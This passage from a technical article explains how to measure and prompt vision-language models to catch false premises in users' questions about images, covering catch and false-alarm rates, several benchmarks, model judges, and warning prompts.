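# Prompting vision-language models to check a user's claims against an image

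## What it means to catch a false claim about an image

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal large language model, takes an image and some text and replies in text. People ask these models about photographs, charts and scanned documents, and sometimes the question contains a mistake. For example, a user might ask what colour the cat is when the photo has no cat. A careful reply would point this out, but many replies name a colour anyway. Developers who cannot retrain the model can warn it that the question may be wrong, have it describe the image first, have it reason longer or review its answer, ask it about each assumption separately, or check the finished answer with an outside tool. Judging any of these methods requires a clear idea of what counts as pointing out the mistake, and of where a model goes wrong when it fails to do so.

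### How the image and the question reach the model

The language part of the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers, so an image has to be put into the same form. In the usual design, described in *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), a vision encoder produces a list of numbers for each small patch of the image, and a further step converts these lists into visual tokens that the language model can take in alongside words. The visual tokens come before the question's tokens, and each token can draw only on those before it. The model then writes its reply one token at a time.

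In a model of this design, therefore, the encoding of the image cannot depend on the question. The model uses the same visual tokens to answer "Is there a cat?" and "What colour is the cat?" If it handles one well and the other badly, the problem arises after the encoding.

A developer can also write a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives with whatever the user sends. It typically sets the model's role and general rules. A warning that questions may not match the image would normally go there.

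### Premises, asked and assumed

A premise is something that a user takes for granted about the image when asking a question. The notion comes from the philosophy of language. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines presupposing as taking something for granted, or at least acting as if one does, as background that everyone in the conversation shares. Often the word "the" is enough to trigger a presupposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists definite descriptions among the expressions that do so. For example, someone who says that the prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago stood up takes it for granted that the country has one.

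A false premise is a premise that the image contradicts. In *Question Relevance in VQA*, Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) observed that "What is the girl wearing?" makes sense only for an image with a girl in it. The benchmark *MMOOC* (2026), a fixed set of test questions, separates false entities, such as a dog that is not in the image, from false attributes, such as a hat on a man who is pictured bareheaded.

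One invented example will serve from here on. A photo shows a brown dog on a sofa beside a red cushion, and the user asks: "What breed is the cat on the sofa beside the red cushion?" The question has these premises:

- There is a cat.
- There is a sofa, and the cat is on it.
- There is a cushion, and it is red.
- The cat is beside the cushion.

The user is wrong only about the animal. Strictly speaking, the claims about where the cat is are also false, because there is no cat, but a reply that denied them all would mislead the user, since there is an animal on the sofa beside the cushion.

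A catch is a reply that says or plainly shows that a premise is false, whether or not it also answers the question. "There is no cat in this photo; the animal on the sofa is a dog" is a catch. "That is a dog rather than a cat, and it looks like a chocolate Labrador" is a catch that also answers what the user presumably wanted to know. "The dog looks like a chocolate Labrador" counts too, although it corrects the user only implicitly. "It looks like a Burmese", which is a brown breed of cat, is a miss. The catch rate is the share of false-premise questions in which the model catches the false premise. A false alarm is a reply that disputes a true premise, for instance by denying that there is a cushion when there is one.

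Researchers disagree about the best reply. The question-writing instructions in *MMOOC* require the correct answer to be "I can't answer". The annotation guide in *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) calls for a direct answer to the new question and an explicit correction of the wrong detail. By the definition above, replying only "I can't answer" does not catch the false claim, because it leaves the user believing there is a cat in the image.

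The user might also have asked, "Is there a cat on the sofa?" That question is about the claim itself, while in the breed question the claim is embedded, that is, assumed inside a question about something else. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) treats these as two different demands on a model: judging whether an object exists, and recognising that a request presupposes an absent object. Unlike the direct question, the breed question gives no sign in its wording that there is anything to judge.

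The standard example, now dated, comes from Qian, Zhang and colleagues' *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (2024). They showed LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, an image without a cat. The model correctly said no when asked whether there was a cat, but described a cat when asked what colour it was. They also found that leading models already handled misleading questions fairly well when these began with "Is", "Are" or "Can", so they built their benchmark, MAD-Bench, mainly from questions that began with words such as "What" and "How".

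The cat is a single example from a superseded model, but newer models show the same gap. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tested newer models on confusable absent objects, which are not in the image but look like something that is, such as a magazine where there is a newspaper. When the models reasoned before answering, more than two thirds of their errors on embedded claims were on images where the same model, asked directly, had said the object was absent.

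### Three ways to miss a false premise

Suppose the model calls the dog a Burmese cat. It may not have seen that the animal is a dog, perhaps because the dog is curled up with its face hidden and the model's encoding of the photo fits a cat as well as a dog. It may have seen the dog but never compared that fact with the question, so that it would report a dog if asked directly but picks a cat breed when asked for a breed. Or it may have noticed the mismatch and answered anyway. Here, a model "sees" a fact when its encoding of the image holds the information in a form that its answers could use, and it "notices" a mismatch when its written reasoning, or some measurable signal inside it, registers the conflict.

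Asking the model directly whether there is a cat in the image helps to tell these failures apart. If it answers that there is, it probably did not recognise the dog. If it answers that there is not, then unless it guessed, it had the information and either left it unused or overrode it. The original reply does not show which, though written reasoning sometimes does. Wang and colleagues report a case in which Qwen3.5-Plus, asked which side of a street sign the licence plate was on, wrote that there was no licence plate and then placed it to the right.

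The distinction matters mainly because a remedy for one failure can do almost nothing for another. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers in a similar way, into evidence not seen, evidence badly reasoned about, and evidence seen but not used. To measure seeing, they had the model draw a box around every instance of the thing in question. One test set has counting questions about edited pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with an extra leg. On it, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of the questions but gave the right count for only 4.2%. Allowing more visual tokens per image raised the share with the right number of boxes to 43.7%, but the share with the right count rose only to 8.1%, so the model made little use of what it newly saw. On questions about small objects in large images, the same change raised accuracy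 from 59.2% to 82.7%. Step-by-step reasoning without the extra tokens did not make up for the missing detail, and accuracy was 58.1%.

These questions contain no false premise. The model's general knowledge of pigs competes with the image, and a user's mistaken claim may work differently. The same reservation applies to the estimates of Veikherman and colleagues, who asked about the colour, material or shape of objects that were in the picture. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representations, to detect whether the visual tokens encoded the right answer. They estimate that in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, the model had encoded the evidence but failed to use it. After allowing for the probe's own mistakes, they put the shares at no less than 77.5% and 61.0%. Both models are small and no longer recent. *Seeing but Not Believing*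 (2025) reports a similar result using a different measure, finding that the deeper layers of several models attended to the relevant part of the image even when the answer was wrong.

The closest large-scale evidence that models answer despite detecting a mismatch comes from an analogous case, in which the image is missing. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced the image with a black rectangle and kept the question. In 28.1% of 9,000 trials across nine open models, the blank image registered (sentences such as "The image is completely black" became more probable) and shifted the model's output probabilities, but the model still invented an answer. The rate varied widely by model. Two Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93–98% of trials, whereas Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. A missing image is a much cruder mismatch than a dog that someone has called a cat, but the result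 is a reason not to assume that a model that registers a problem will mention it.

The procedures that developers use aim at different failures.

| Procedure | What it consists of | Failure it aims to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | A standing instruction that the question may not match the image and that the model should compare the two | No comparison; also answering anyway, if the instruction tells the model to report a mismatch |
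| Describe-first prompting | The model writes down what the image shows before it answers | No comparison |
| Longer reasoning or review | The model writes more intermediate steps, or goes over its own answer again | No comparison |
| Premise checking | A program or the model extracts the premises and tests each against the image as a question of its own | No comparison; also answering anyway, if a program acts on each "no" |
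| Post-hoc correction | A program checks the finished answer, often with an outside tool such as an object detector, and rewrites it | Not seeing, if the tool sees better than the model; also answering anyway |

Most of these procedures target the model's failure to compare the claim with the image, which is the failure that extra text can most plausibly repair. A warning does not change the visual tokens. Premise checking turns the embedded claim about the cat into the direct question that LLaVA-1.5 could already answer, but if the model mistakes the curled-up dog for a cat, it will wrongly answer "yes" to the direct question too. Correcting that mistake requires a sharper encoding of the image or a second system that recognizes its contents more accurately.

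### Why silence is not always an error

Human listeners also let false descriptions pass. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) explains why by comparing conversation with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls breaks the rules, and the count stays at three. In conversation, by contrast, if someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within limits and provided that nobody objects. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation.

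Stalnaker considers what a listener might do when he knows that a speaker's presupposition is false. Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob can say that the baby is a girl, or he can say "She is ten months old" and leave Alice to correct her own assumption (the counterpart of replying "The dog looks like a chocolate Labrador"). In another case, which Stalnaker takes from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, Alice remarks at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the man is drinking Perrier. The description served only to pick the man out, so Bob may let it stand rather than interrupt with a distracting correction. He then accepts for the purposes of the conversation that the man is drinking a martini, without believing it.

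How much a false premise matters depends on its role in the question. Suppose the animal on the sofa is not a cat. If the user asks "What breed is the cat on the sofa?", a model that answers without correcting the premise will be wrong. If the user asks "What colour is the cushion beside the cat?", the cat only helps to locate the cushion, so "Red" would be true and sufficient. Even then, leaving the mistake uncorrected may do harm, because a blind user who relies on the model to learn what the photo contains would go on believing that it shows a cat. The essay *Pragmatic Accommodation* draws on experiments begun by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, in which people tacitly accepted false presuppositions in definite descriptions (phrases such as "the cat"), and argues that this had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The parallel with a model's user is loose, because those people were answering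 misleading questions rather than receiving replies, but it is a reason not to assume that an unchallenged premise is harmless.

Some old evidence suggests that people prefer to be told when a question rests on a false premise. Ray and colleagues had online workers compare a system that always answered with one that could object that a question did not seem meaningful for the image. On false-premise questions, the workers chose the objecting system 78.2% of the time and the always-answering system 1.4%. The comparison favored the objecting system, though, because systems in 2016 often answered such questions with nonsense.

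Bob's tact does not excuse every model that leaves a false claim uncorrected. Bob knows about the Perrier, but a model that never compared the question with the image may give the same reply as a tactful listener, word for word. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore do not score an uncorrected answer as an error in itself, since it may reflect either accommodation or a failure to detect the mismatch. A low catch rate is weaker evidence of a fault when the false premises only identify something in the image than when the answers depend on them.

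## Measuring catches and false alarms

A developer can test whether a prompt helps by asking the model the same false-premise questions with and without it and comparing the catch rates. But catch rates don't measure false alarms. A prompt that makes a model question more claims will probably raise the catch rate, but it may also lead the model to reject true claims, such as that there is a red cushion in a photo that plainly shows one.

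### Two rates

The catch rate is calculated only from false-premise questions. The false-alarm rate is the number of replies that dispute a true premise, divided by the number of questions whose premises are all true, so it cannot be calculated from a test that contains only false premises.

Leaving out the false-alarm rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers every question by saying that the thing in question is not in the image, while another compares each question with the image. On 100 false-premise questions, the first model catches all 100 and the second catches 80. On 100 true-premise questions, however, the first raises 100 false alarms and the second perhaps five. A model that ignored the image and objected at random to 30% of questions would have a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The gap between the two rates therefore shows whether a model can tell true premises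 from false ones. A prompt that raises both rates by the same amount makes the model object more often but does not make it better at distinguishing the two kinds of premise.

The cleanest controls are matched pairs, in which the true and false versions of a question differ only in the planted mistake. *RPCBench* (2026), a text-only test of requests for recommendations, includes 400 such pairs. The eleven models tested wrongly objected to 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) and caught the mistake in 2,176 of 4,400 flawed ones (49.45%). In 2,158 cases (49.05%), a model got both halves of the pair right. A model that always objects or never objects scores zero on this paired count. The same design works for questions about images, although the text-only rates do not carry over.

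The tests described here measure false alarms only on questions whose premises are all true, so they miss any false alarm on a question that also contains a false premise. For example, if a reply to the question about the cat on the sofa denied both the cat and the cushion, it would be both a catch and a false alarm, but the tests would record only the catch.

### When most questions are sound

How often the model's corrections are right depends on the share of questions that contain a mistake, as well as on the two rates. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 50 (5%) have a false premise. A model with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would catch 40 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly dispute about 48 of the 950 true premises, so more than half of its corrections would be wrong.

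In general, if s is the share of questions with a false premise, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of corrections that are right is

sc ÷ (sc + (1 − s)f).

The table keeps the catch rate at 80% and varies the rest.

| Questions with a false premise | False-alarm rate | Catches per 1,000 questions | False alarms per 1,000 questions | Corrections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
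| 5% | 5% | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| 5% | 1% | 40 | 10 | 19% |
| 1% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| 50% | 5% | 400 | 25 | 6% |

The last row shows a test set in which half the claims are true and half are false. The model is the same as in the first row, but here its corrections look almost entirely trustworthy. To predict how trustworthy they would be in a product, a developer has to estimate how often its users are mistaken. If users are seldom mistaken, a few points on the false-alarm rate matter more than many points on the catch rate. For example, if 5% of questions contain a mistake and the model catches 80% of those mistakes, right corrections outnumber wrong ones only if the false-alarm rate stays below about 4.2%.

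The false-alarm rate does not measure harm, which depends partly on whether the user can see the photo. If a model wrongly denies that there is a cushion in the photo, a sighted user will dismiss the denial, but a blind user may believe it.

### What models do without a warning

FPCO-Dialog, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, provides baseline figures for 20 models. Its 1,080 images are divided evenly among people, vehicles, animals and food, and among three levels of visual clutter. Each image comes with ten questions about one object, which the model answers in order, with the earlier questions and its own replies in its context. The first three questions describe the object correctly, and the other seven repeat one false description, such as calling a train a bus. The false description is about the object's identity in a third of the dialogues, an attribute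 such as its colour in another third, and its location in the rest. Language models drafted the questions and the false descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand.

The main score is CorrTP@K, the share of false-premise questions up to turn K that the model corrects:

CorrTP@K = Σ I(eᵢ = 1 and cᵢ = 1) ÷ Σ I(eᵢ = 1)

The sums run over all replies up to turn K. The value eᵢ is 1 if the question that reply i answers contains the false premise, and cᵢ is 1 if a judge marks the reply as a correction. The function I(…) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At turn 10, the formula gives the catch rate over 7,560 replies per model, and on the first three turns it gives the false-alarm rate.

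Averaged over the 20 models, the catch rate was about 0.56 for identity, 0.41 for attributes and 0.15 for location. The false-alarm rate was about 0.01. Differences between models were very large, and the table shows a selection.

| Model | Catch rate, turns 4–10 | Catch rate, turn 4 | Catch rate, turn 10 | False-alarm rate, turns 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
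| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.4% | 64.5% | 65.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 63.3% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58.8% | 60.3% | 58.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.7% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 50.6% | 47.5% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 36.8% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7.9% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Newer models do not correct false descriptions more often. GPT-5.4 corrected them half as often as GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 hardly ever did. This does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 sees less, because all the false descriptions in this benchmark serve to pick out an object, and that is when a listener has the most reason to let a mistake pass. When asked about "the bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform, which is a useful answer about the train. The protocol does not include a direct question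 about whether the image contains a bus, which would have helped show whether the model missed the mistake or detected it without correcting it.

All 20 models had false alarm rates below 3%, but when few questions contain mistakes, a large share of a model's corrections can still be wrong. If 5% of questions contained a mistake and Qwen-VL-Max kept its rates from the table, it would make about 34 right corrections and 16 wrong ones in every 1,000 questions.

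In ten of the 20 models, the catch rate fell by more than five points between the first false question and the last. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell furthest, by 16 points, with most of the drop at the second false question. A fall may mean that the model has started to accept the user's description, or that it has corrected the user once and does not repeat the correction. The turn 4 column is therefore the better guide for predicting how a model will handle a single question.

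The low figure for location needs similar care. In one dialogue the false description was "gray road bicycle on the right", and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the user's question by confirming that the bicycle had drop handlebars, without correcting the description. Ma and colleagues also reworded the false descriptions for 30 images in two ways and tested three models on them. These models corrected 75% of identity errors, 73% of attribute errors and 59% of location errors. In the main test, no model corrected more than about 34% of location errors even at the first false question, so the wording or the choice of images probably accounts for much of the original gap. Resampling the images of the main test never changed the order of the three types, even with only ten images for each combination of type, object and clutter. But when the researchers picked at random between the two rewordings,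 the order of identity, attribute, location held in only 73% of 1,000 draws. They consider the lower rate for location fairly robust, but not the difference between identity and attributes.

Ma and colleagues did not test a corrective prompt. They gave every model the same neutral system prompt, which told it to be a helpful assistant and to answer from the image and the conversation. The catch rates are therefore a baseline that a warning prompt would have to improve on. The false-alarm rates are also a baseline, and they could differ under a warning prompt. They also don't show whether catching a mistake makes a model more likely to reject the next true description, because the true questions all come before the first false one.

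### What the controls contain

*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JBA, a set that includes true-premise controls and divides premises more finely, into thirteen types. Six concern what is directly visible: the existence, appearance, number and state of things, written text, and the meaning of symbols. Five concern relations and context: spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotions, and the kind of scene. The last two are logical relations and common-sense knowledge.

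A program produces the questions in three steps. A vision-language model looks for a premise of a given type in a photo, then writes a short caption that contains it. A language model writes a question that takes the premise for granted while asking about something else in the caption. For a false-premise question, the language model first replaces the original premise with a contradictory one.

Li and colleagues describe their first measure, False Premise Coverage (FPC), as the share of all questions for which the model correctly identifies a false premise. The printed formula instead adds up the model's "false premise" and "true premise" labels and divides by the number of questions, without checking whether any label is correct. If each question gets one label, every model scores 100%. The published scores fit plain accuracy, the share of questions the model labels correctly, on a set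 in which half the premises are true and half are false. They fit neither the description nor the formula well.

On that assumption, the catch and false-alarm rates can be calculated from the published scores. The precision column below, taken directly from the paper, shows the share of a model's "false premise" labels that were correct.

| Model, without further training | FPC | Precision of "false premise" labels | Implied catch rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
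|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.4% | 82.7% | about 31% | about 7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.9% | 72.9% | about 51% | about 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.0% | 84.0% | about 54% | about 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 84.0% | about 64% | about 12% |

These models are small and no longer current, but their results still show how precision figures can mislead. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B called a premise false, it was right 84% of the time, on a set where half the premises were false. If only 5% of questions contained a false premise, its implied catch and false-alarm rates would produce 32 right corrections and 114 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so nearly four in five corrections would be wrong. Accuracy alone is also a poor summary. LLaVA-1.5-7B has higher accuracy than LLaVA-OneVision but nearly three times the implied false-alarm rate.

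The implied false-alarm rates are several times those in FPCO-Dialog. Errors in the control questions, which are supposed to have true premises, may partly explain the difference. Li and colleagues say they generated the questions fully automatically, and they report no human review. If an error in the program's reading of a photo gave a control question a false premise, a model that correctly objected would be scored as raising a false alarm.

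*HaloQuest* (2024) has a different sort of control. Its evaluation set contains 304 false-premise questions, 183 visually difficult questions, and 121 questions that the image gives too little information to answer. The visually difficult questions, which require skills such as counting or judging where things are, can expose a model that objects to everything. But they are not true-premise versions of the false-premise questions, so a low score on them may reflect bad counting as easily as needless objections.

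*MMOOC* comes closer to measuring false alarms. Some of its questions have a false premise and require a refusal, while others have a misleading premise but can still be answered. One example calls a photograph a Picasso painting from 1920 and asks what object is in the centre. A model loses marks for refusing to answer, so these questions test over-refusal well. They don't test false alarms as defined here, because the premise about Picasso is false and a model that says so has made a catch.

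Such differences in design can affect scores more than the differences between models do. On open-ended false-premise questions in MMOOC, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.5 out of 100, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a far smaller model, scored 86. In FPCO-Dialog, the preview version of the same Gemini model corrected 80% of identity errors. The two Gemini versions may differ, but a gap that large more likely comes from the questions, the settings or the scoring than from what the model can see. Catch rates from different tests should therefore not be compared.

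MMOOC also asks the questions without the image, a check that other tests could copy. Gemma-4-26B then refused 92% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4%. The researchers suggest that the wording of some questions gives them away, or that some models are simply cautious. The refusals may also be appropriate, since a model should refuse when there is no image. The check is only a warning sign, and matched true-premise questions would settle the matter better.

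### Deciding what counts as a catch

The 20 models in FPCO-Dialog produced 216,000 replies, too many for people to read, so Ma and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, mark them. Each judge received the correct wording of the question, the false wording and the reply, and marked whether the reply corrected the planted mistake. The score is the average of the two marks.

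The judges did not receive the image. This keeps their task simple, because they don't need to interpret images well, but it means they can't check whether the model identified the object correctly. If the user calls a train a bus and the model replies that there is no bus, only a lorry, the reply still satisfies the marking rule.

To check the judges, two of the researchers marked 360 replies without knowing the judges' marks. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.86 between the two researchers and 0.83 to 0.86 between each researcher and each judge, so by this measure the judges were about as good as a second person. Kappa between the judges was higher, at 0.96, which suggests that they share some marking tendencies. That would make a second model judge a weaker safeguard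 than it appears.

Both judges were also among the models under test. Excluding each judge's marks on its own replies changed GPT-5.4's score from 29.4% to 28.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from 58.8% to 59.1%, and the ranking stayed the same. A bigger problem is that all 360 replies used to compare the judges with people came from false-premise turns, so the judges were not checked on true-premise turns. A judge that mistook one ordinary answer in a hundred for an objection would produce a false-alarm rate of 1% even for a model that never objected.

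*MMOOC* uses three judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none of which is among the models under test. In a sample of 2,000 replies, people agreed with the judges on 96.78% of the marks for whether a reply was a refusal and 89.34% of the marks for whether its reasoning was sound. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so they are not comparable with kappa. The older *HaloQuest* leaderboard shows human marks beside those of its automatic judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, so readers can see where they differ.

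Some replies correct a false claim and then carry on as if it were true, such as "There is no cat in the photo. It is probably a Burmese." Even a perfect judge would count this as a catch under both the definition used here and the marking rule in FPCO-Dialog, though it hardly helps the user. Other replies correct the mistake and then answer about the real object, as when Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that the "sedan" was a pickup truck and added that it was facing left. A test of a prompt should therefore record separately whether the rest of the reply agrees with the correction. Otherwise a prompt can raise the catch rate merely by making the model add a disclaimer before the same invented answer.

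The judge should also grade only what the user will read. In the licence-plate case from PVFH-Bench, a judge that read the model's written reasoning as well might credit the model with a catch the user never saw.

### How many questions a claim needs

A catch rate from a small set is a rough estimate. If the true rate is near 50%, then 19 times out of 20 a test with 30 questions will measure it to within about 18 percentage points, one with 50 questions to within 14, and one with 300 to within 6.

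A large benchmark can still base each reported rate on few questions. *MMOOC* contains over 41,000 pairs of images and questions, but nearly all the refusal rates it reports for a given type and format are multiples of two percentage points, as they would be with about 50 questions per type and format. If each rate does come from so few questions, the refusal rates of 60% for GPT-4o and 46% for o1 on open-ended false-premise questions are too close to establish which model is better at them.

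Li and colleagues report a margin of 0.08 or 0.09 for untrained models' FPC scores on the two reasoning types combined, compared with 0.04 for the whole set. The scores are percentages, so the margins are presumably fractions, which would make 0.08 or 0.09 eight or nine percentage points. That is more than the 2.6-point difference between InternVL3-8B (81.7%) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (84.3%) on those types. The margin for any one of the thirteen types would generally be wider.

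Repeated questions about one image add less precision than questions about different images. FPCO-Dialog yields 2,520 replies per model for each type of mistake, but they come from 360 images, and the seven replies about each image concern the same object and the same error. Its precision is therefore closer to that of 360 separate questions than 2,520.

Measuring false alarms requires the largest samples because the rates that matter are low. A model that raises no false alarms in 50 true-premise questions may still have a rate of nearly 6%, which in the example above would make most of its corrections wrong. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 true-premise questions if the model raises no false alarms, and more if it raises any.

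## Warning the model that the question may be wrong

Telling the model that the user may be mistaken helps it catch more of the user's mistakes with the least extra computation. A warning prompt needs no outside tool or second request to the model, and the extra words take little computation to process. The main risk is more false alarms, because the model receives the warning with every question, even when the user is right.

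### Writing the warning

A warning can state a general caution, list the things to compare, give the model explicit permission to correct or reject the question, and show examples of good replies. The first three fit into about 80 words:

> The user's question may describe the image wrongly. Before answering, check whether each thing the question mentions is in the image, and whether the question is right about its type, appearance, number and position. If a detail is wrong, say which one, then answer as far as the image allows. If you cannot make out a detail, say so. If everything matches, answer the question without mentioning the check.

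This prompt is an untested illustration. Given the question about the breed of the cat on the sofa, a model that follows the prompt would check the cat, the sofa, the cushion and their positions against the photo, and find that only the cat is wrong. It should then say that the animal is a dog and name its likely breed.

The last sentence of the prompt is for questions that match the image. If the user asks what breed the dog on the sofa is, the model should simply name the breed. Without that sentence, it might begin every reply by confirming that the sofa and the cushion are present. The instruction to say which detail is wrong helps the user judge the correction. A sighted user can check the claim that there is no cat, but can do little with a reply that only says the question does not fit the image.

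If the prompt includes examples, some should show sound questions with plain answers, because a model that sees only corrections may correct every question. The evidence that examples help is indirect. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models worked examples with answers. Accuracy rose by 8 to 18.5 points on average when the type of example matched the way the researchers had built the test question. But the examples were the source questions or sub-questions behind each test question, so their answers probably gave the model facts about the image that a developer writing a standing prompt would not have. The experiment also did not test false premises.

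### Where to put it

The system prompt is the simplest place for the warning, because the developer writes it once and leaves the user's message unchanged. The developer can also add the warning to each message, before or after the question, but the model may then treat it as the user's own words.

The warning's position also matters because the language part of the model processes each token using only the tokens before it. A warning in the system prompt normally comes first, so the model can use it while processing the image and the question. A warning after the question can influence only the reply.

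Qian and colleagues put their warning before the question, or elsewhere if the model required it, while Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) put theirs after the question in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* Neither team reports comparing positions on the same questions, so developers have to test which position works better for each model.

### The MAD-Bench paragraph

The best-known experiment, MAD-Bench, is now dated. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write misleading questions about images, filtered them by hand and kept 1,000. They tested five models with and without a paragraph of about 240 words added to the prompt, which they had written with GPT-4's help.

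The paragraph tells the model to think step by step and to analyse the image first, including its objects, people, setting and text. The model must then check the question against the image under six headings: visible elements, quantities, descriptive terms such as colours, setting, ambiguities, and whether the question makes sense for the scene. Its reply must clarify or correct any inconsistency it finds.

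The table shows the share of questions that did not mislead the model, before and after the change.

| Model | All questions | Absent objects | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | 18.69% → 82.25% | 17.96% → 85.85% | 31.25% → 16.67% |
| Phi-3-vision | 28.08% → 51.46% | 25.29% → 50.54% | 59.38% → 53.57% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7b | 46.53% → 60.64% | 46.73% → 62.32% | 40.62% → 44.83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13b | 49.65% → 68.21% | 49.61% → 71.33% | 68.75% → 45.16% |
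| GPT-4V | 82.82% → 92.23% | 83.16% → 93.86% | 51.61% → 41.38% |

The overall scores mostly reflect one kind of mistake, because 778 of the 1,000 questions concern absent objects. The scores also don't quite measure how often models caught the mistake, because GPT-4o judged only whether the question had misled the model. For counting questions, for example, the criteria accepted a request for clarification. GPT-4o's judging seems sound, since it agreed with human marks on 98% of 500 replies.

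With the warning paragraph in its prompt, MiniCPM, a small open model, scored about as well as GPT-4V did without it. MiniCPM may have already detected that the objects were absent but used that information only when told to compare the question with the image. Alternatively, the paragraph may have made it object to most questions regardless of the image. The experiment cannot rule this out because every question in MAD-Bench is misleading, so it did not measure how often the model wrongly objects to accurate questions. However, MiniCPM's counting score fell, which is some evidence against the second explanation, since objecting to most questions should have raised that score too.

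Even if the gain is real, the warning may not have caused it. The paragraph also includes instructions to reason step by step, analyze the image and check consistency in detail, and any of these might help without the warning. Qian and colleagues tested only the complete paragraph. They would have had to remove its parts one at a time to find out which mattered.

The counting results are weak evidence of harm. Scores fell for four of the five models, but the category has only 32 questions, and the percentages suggest that a few replies went unscored. The largest fall, LLaVA-NeXT-13b's, appears to be from 22 right out of 32 to 14 out of 31. If chance alone decided whether each model's score rose or fell, at least four of five would fall about 19% of the time. The decline could still be real, because the paragraph tells the model to verify the number in the question, and a model that counts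 badly may confirm a false number.

### A four-word instruction

Yang and colleagues came closer to testing a warning by itself. Their test, ISEval, uses questions with images from two mathematical collections, MathVision and MathVista. GPT-4o planted one of seven kinds of error in each question, and human reviewers filtered the results until there were 300 questions of each kind. Ten models answered each question twice, once without a warning and once with the added instruction to "check for premise errors". OpenAI's o3 judged whether each reply identified the planted error, and people checked its judgements.

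The first two columns of figures cover all seven kinds of error, and the last two cover the four that the researchers class as conflicts between text and image.

| Model | All errors, no instruction | All errors, with instruction | Conflicts, no instruction | Conflicts, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.71% | 55.14% | 3.25% | 51.83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.95% | 57.72% | 16.17% | 46.34% |
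| Grok 3 | 15.14% | 58.14% | 12.75% | 51.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.43% | 39.10% | 3.42% | 33.84% |
| aya-vision-32b | 5.62% | 48.62% | 3.34% | 47.34% |
| aya-vision-8b | 5.33% | 35.05% | 3.50% | 34.08% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.48% | 30.86% | 3.42% | 28.25% |
| InternVL3-38B | 3.67% | 26.72% | 1.92% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 4.05% | 21.71% | 2.34% | 20.50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.90% | 19.33% | 2.17% | 13.92% |

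Detection rose for every model, so a large effect does not require a long checklist. Unprompted scores are also a poor guide to what a model can detect. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more than four times as many errors as GPT-4o without the instruction, but the two were less than three points apart with it. GPT-5's catch rate of about 8% in FPCO-Dialog, where it had only a neutral prompt, may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would respond to a warning.

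These figures apply only partly to false claims about photographs. One of the paper's examples is equivalent to the cat question, because the text refers to "only four rings" but the image shows eight. But the category of conflicts between text and image also includes missing information, contradictory conditions and misused terms. In another example, the question gives a square a "radius of 10 cm", which a reader can reject without looking at the picture.

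Some of the planted errors may not need correction. One category includes both incorrect conditions and irrelevant ones, which don't affect the answer, and a user might well prefer a model that ignored the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o flagged none of the 300 questions in this category without the instruction and 39% with it.

ISEval has the same gap as MAD-Bench, because every question is faulty. A reply had to identify the planted error to count as a success, but it could still have counted if it also named two imaginary errors.

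### The effect on sound questions

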